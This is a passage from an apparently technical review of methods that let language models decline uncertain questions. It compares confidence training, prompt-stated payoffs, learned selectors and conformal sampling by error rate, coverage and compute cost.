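| Trained to give one per step | 38.5% | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.207 | 2.13 | 2.61 |

The training more than doubled the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers without reducing its accuracy. The paper's headline figures, 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5, measure improvement. GPT-5, which had no special training for this task, still had the higher ratio because it solved far more problems to begin with.

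Wu and colleagues also tried a signal that doesn't require the model to state a percentage. Their training algorithm already uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction at the last token had the largest gain of all on BeyondAIME (1.202).

### Getting a model to follow the threshold itself

Wu et al. attributed their failed attempt to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once. He et al. found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm Wu et al. used. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

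In a group of eight answers with six right and two wrong, each right answer earns a reward of 1, and each wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% or −9 at 90%. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives 0.58 for right answers and −1.73 for wrong ones at both thresholds, so the training signal is the same. The threshold makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

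He et al. dropped the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%, so a few cases can dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than declining, but it keeps the late stages of training stable.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 questions. As the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average rate of declining on eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions it answered) rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore respond to different targets, although it fell short of the 90% target. On AIME problems, with the target varied in steps of one percentage point, accuracy generally met the target.

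### Using only a prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get the same behaviour without training. In the prompt, they ask the model for its confidence, list five principles such as truthfulness and humility, and give the scores: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is higher than the score for declining when p is above 70%.

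They tested the prompt on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts. The last column shows the results when the system instead ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps the same share of them.

| Model | Errors among answers, plain prompt | Coverage, I-CALM | Errors among answers, I-CALM | Errors, ranking by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
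| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt removes many errors, but all three models still have error rates of at least 30%. A model that answered only when it was more than 70% confident, and whose confidence was accurate, would have an error rate below 30%.

The models also don't seem to use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Using a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which raises the break-even confidence from 70% to 99.4%. GPT-5 mini should then have declined nearly everything, but the error rate among its answers barely moved, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, declining always scored higher, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. Rewarding abstention does make a model more cautious, so I-CALM is an easy way to reduce errors, but stating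 payoffs in the prompt is a poor way to set a threshold.

### Four ways of training and one selector

Terven and colleagues compared training with filtering on the same model, Qwen3-14B, with thinking turned off. They trained it to answer briefly or reply "IDK", using prompts with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. In every variant, the model practised each question three times and sampled eight answers each time:

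- Variant A compares answers in groups of four, and each question keeps one threshold throughout.
- Variant B compares all eight answers together and is otherwise the same as A.
- Variant C also compares all eight, but each question appears with all three thresholds.
- Variant D uses the same prompts as C, but its reward always assumes a threshold of 0.75.

The filter leaves the model unchanged. It prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true, converts the resulting score to a probability with a curve fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions, and shows the answer if the probability is above the threshold. The learned selector works the same way, except that Terven and colleagues first trained a model add-on to recognise correct answers, using 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 questions.

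They repeated all the training with three random seeds. The table averages the results across these seeds and the two test thresholds. The score is the average per question under their rule.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, untrained | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
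| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

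On average, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors on them, but the improvement differed by threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter and the selector answered about the same share of questions (40% and 41%), but 23.0% of the filter's answers were wrong, compared with 16.2% of the selector's. At 0.85, the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%.

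The selector did better than the filter because it learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. The extra labels alone don't explain the gain, since the filter's results hardly changed when Terven and colleagues refit its curve using the same 8,000 labelled answers.

All four trained variants scored much higher than the untrained model with the same kind of prompt. The results are inconclusive about which training choices helped, because the 99% interval included zero for all three comparisons between variants. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold (C compared with D) raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds but lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

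Changing the threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in variant C and 2.2 points in D, whose reward ignored the requested threshold. One likely reason is that this scoring rule always gives a right answer one point more than a wrong one. If all eight samples are answers, changing the threshold shifts every reward by the same amount, and the shift disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. He and colleagues saw a similar failure when they kept b at 1, which gives the same rewards.

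The small training budget limits what the result shows about reinforcement learning in general. Each variant trained on 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues. The selector also had four times as many questions as the variants, though each selector took about 40 minutes to train and each variant about two hours. The result supports trying a selector first when computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show that training a model to decline would still work worse than a selector given a larger budget.

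### Confidence that doesn't carry over to new questions

On NQ-Open, even the selector scored below a system that never answers. At a threshold τ, the score under the rule is

$$\text{score}=\text{coverage}\times(\text{selective accuracy}-\tau)$$

Answering therefore helps only if selective accuracy is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the selector answered 14.7% of the questions and got 54.3% of those right, for a score of 0.147 × (0.543 − 0.65) = −0.016. At 0.85, it answered 4.3% and got 66.2% of those right, for a score of −0.008.

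The selector's probabilities came from TriviaQA and were too high for NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues also ran all three selectors on a fixed set of 200 questions from each source. Of the answers given an estimated probability above 90%, 61 of 62 were right on TriviaQA but only 8 of 13 on NQ-Open. Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much, since the best of the six cut-offs they tried on NQ-Open gave an accuracy of about 65%, only enough to break even at a threshold of 0.65.

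Part of the shortfall may come from the grading. The study counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches a listed answer after minor clean-up. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT. Of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were right in substance. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Correcting these labels raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006, so the selector may be no worse than always abstaining, but there is no evidence that it is better. On TriviaQA, it kept its advantage over the filter after the corrections. The selector was also trained on exact-match labels, so some of its training taught it to reject right answers.

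Methods that train the answering model have the same problem with unfamiliar facts. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so some ability to rank answers transferred. But the model was right only 5.8% of the time, and its calibration error was still 0.459. If it had declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would still have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

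He and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Its selective accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.9 points on new HotpotQA questions, 21 points on AA-Omniscience and 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified. The model scored below zero on the last two, so always abstaining would again have done better. Any of these systems needs labelled questions like those its users ask before its thresholds can be relied on.

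### What each approach costs to run

A system that filters answers must generate each one in full before checking it. When the answer is long, the check takes little computation, because the selector reads the question and answer in one pass and compares two scores. Most of the computation for a declined question therefore goes into generating the rejected answer. Suppose answers average 2,000 tokens and a system declines 70% of questions. For every 1,000 questions, a system that filters generates 2 million tokens, while a model that declines in five tokens generates about 600,000.

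The tokens saved by declining hardly mattered in Terven and colleagues' experiment, because answers could have at most 32 tokens. With longer answers, the savings could reverse the experiment's ranking. Variant C scored 0.033 less per TriviaQA question than the selector but declined 72% of the questions. At the earlier penalty of 0.00001 per token, it would match the selector's score if each refusal saved about 4,600 tokens. This assumes that the gap in score stays the same for long answers and the model declines before it starts reasoning.

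Wu and colleagues' successful method involves training the model, but it requires as much generation as a filter because the model writes its whole solution before stating its confidence.

### Sampling only from answers that pass

A filter also wastes a chance. If one answer fails the check, another attempt at the same question might pass. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, build the check into the sampling:

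1. Draw 20 answers to the question.
2. Have another model, GPT-4o in their tests, rate each claim in each answer from 0 to 1, and multiply the ratings to get a score for the answer.
3. Keep the answers whose score reaches a threshold.
4. Choose at random among those answers and an "abstain" option with a fixed weight β.

If k of the 20 answers pass, the chance of abstaining is

$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)\,k/20}$$

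With β set to 0.1, the system answers 69% of the time when 5 of 20 answers pass, and abstains the other 31%. A filter that checked one answer at random would show it only 25% of the time. The system always abstains if no answers pass, and still abstains 10% of the time if all of them do.

They set the threshold with conformal risk control, using questions whose answers they had already checked. The error rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, so they assign each threshold the highest error rate found at that threshold or any stricter one. Like other conformal limits, the guarantee covers all questions, including those the system declines. It holds when the system chooses among a finite set of samples, but extends to the model's full range of answers only as the number of samples grows.

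The tests used Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. The comparison method deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer, which can leave a proof missing steps. Both methods kept errors within the chosen limit. On mathematics, the new method gave complete solutions more often when the error limit was strict. On biographies, a language model rated the new method's answers higher when refusals were excluded, but rated the shortened biographies higher when refusals were counted.

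This approach uses the most computation. It generates 20 answers instead of a filter's one, and GPT-4o has to rate the claims in each. Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes inefficient when good answers are rare. On a question the model can't answer, the system generates and rates all 20 answers before declining.
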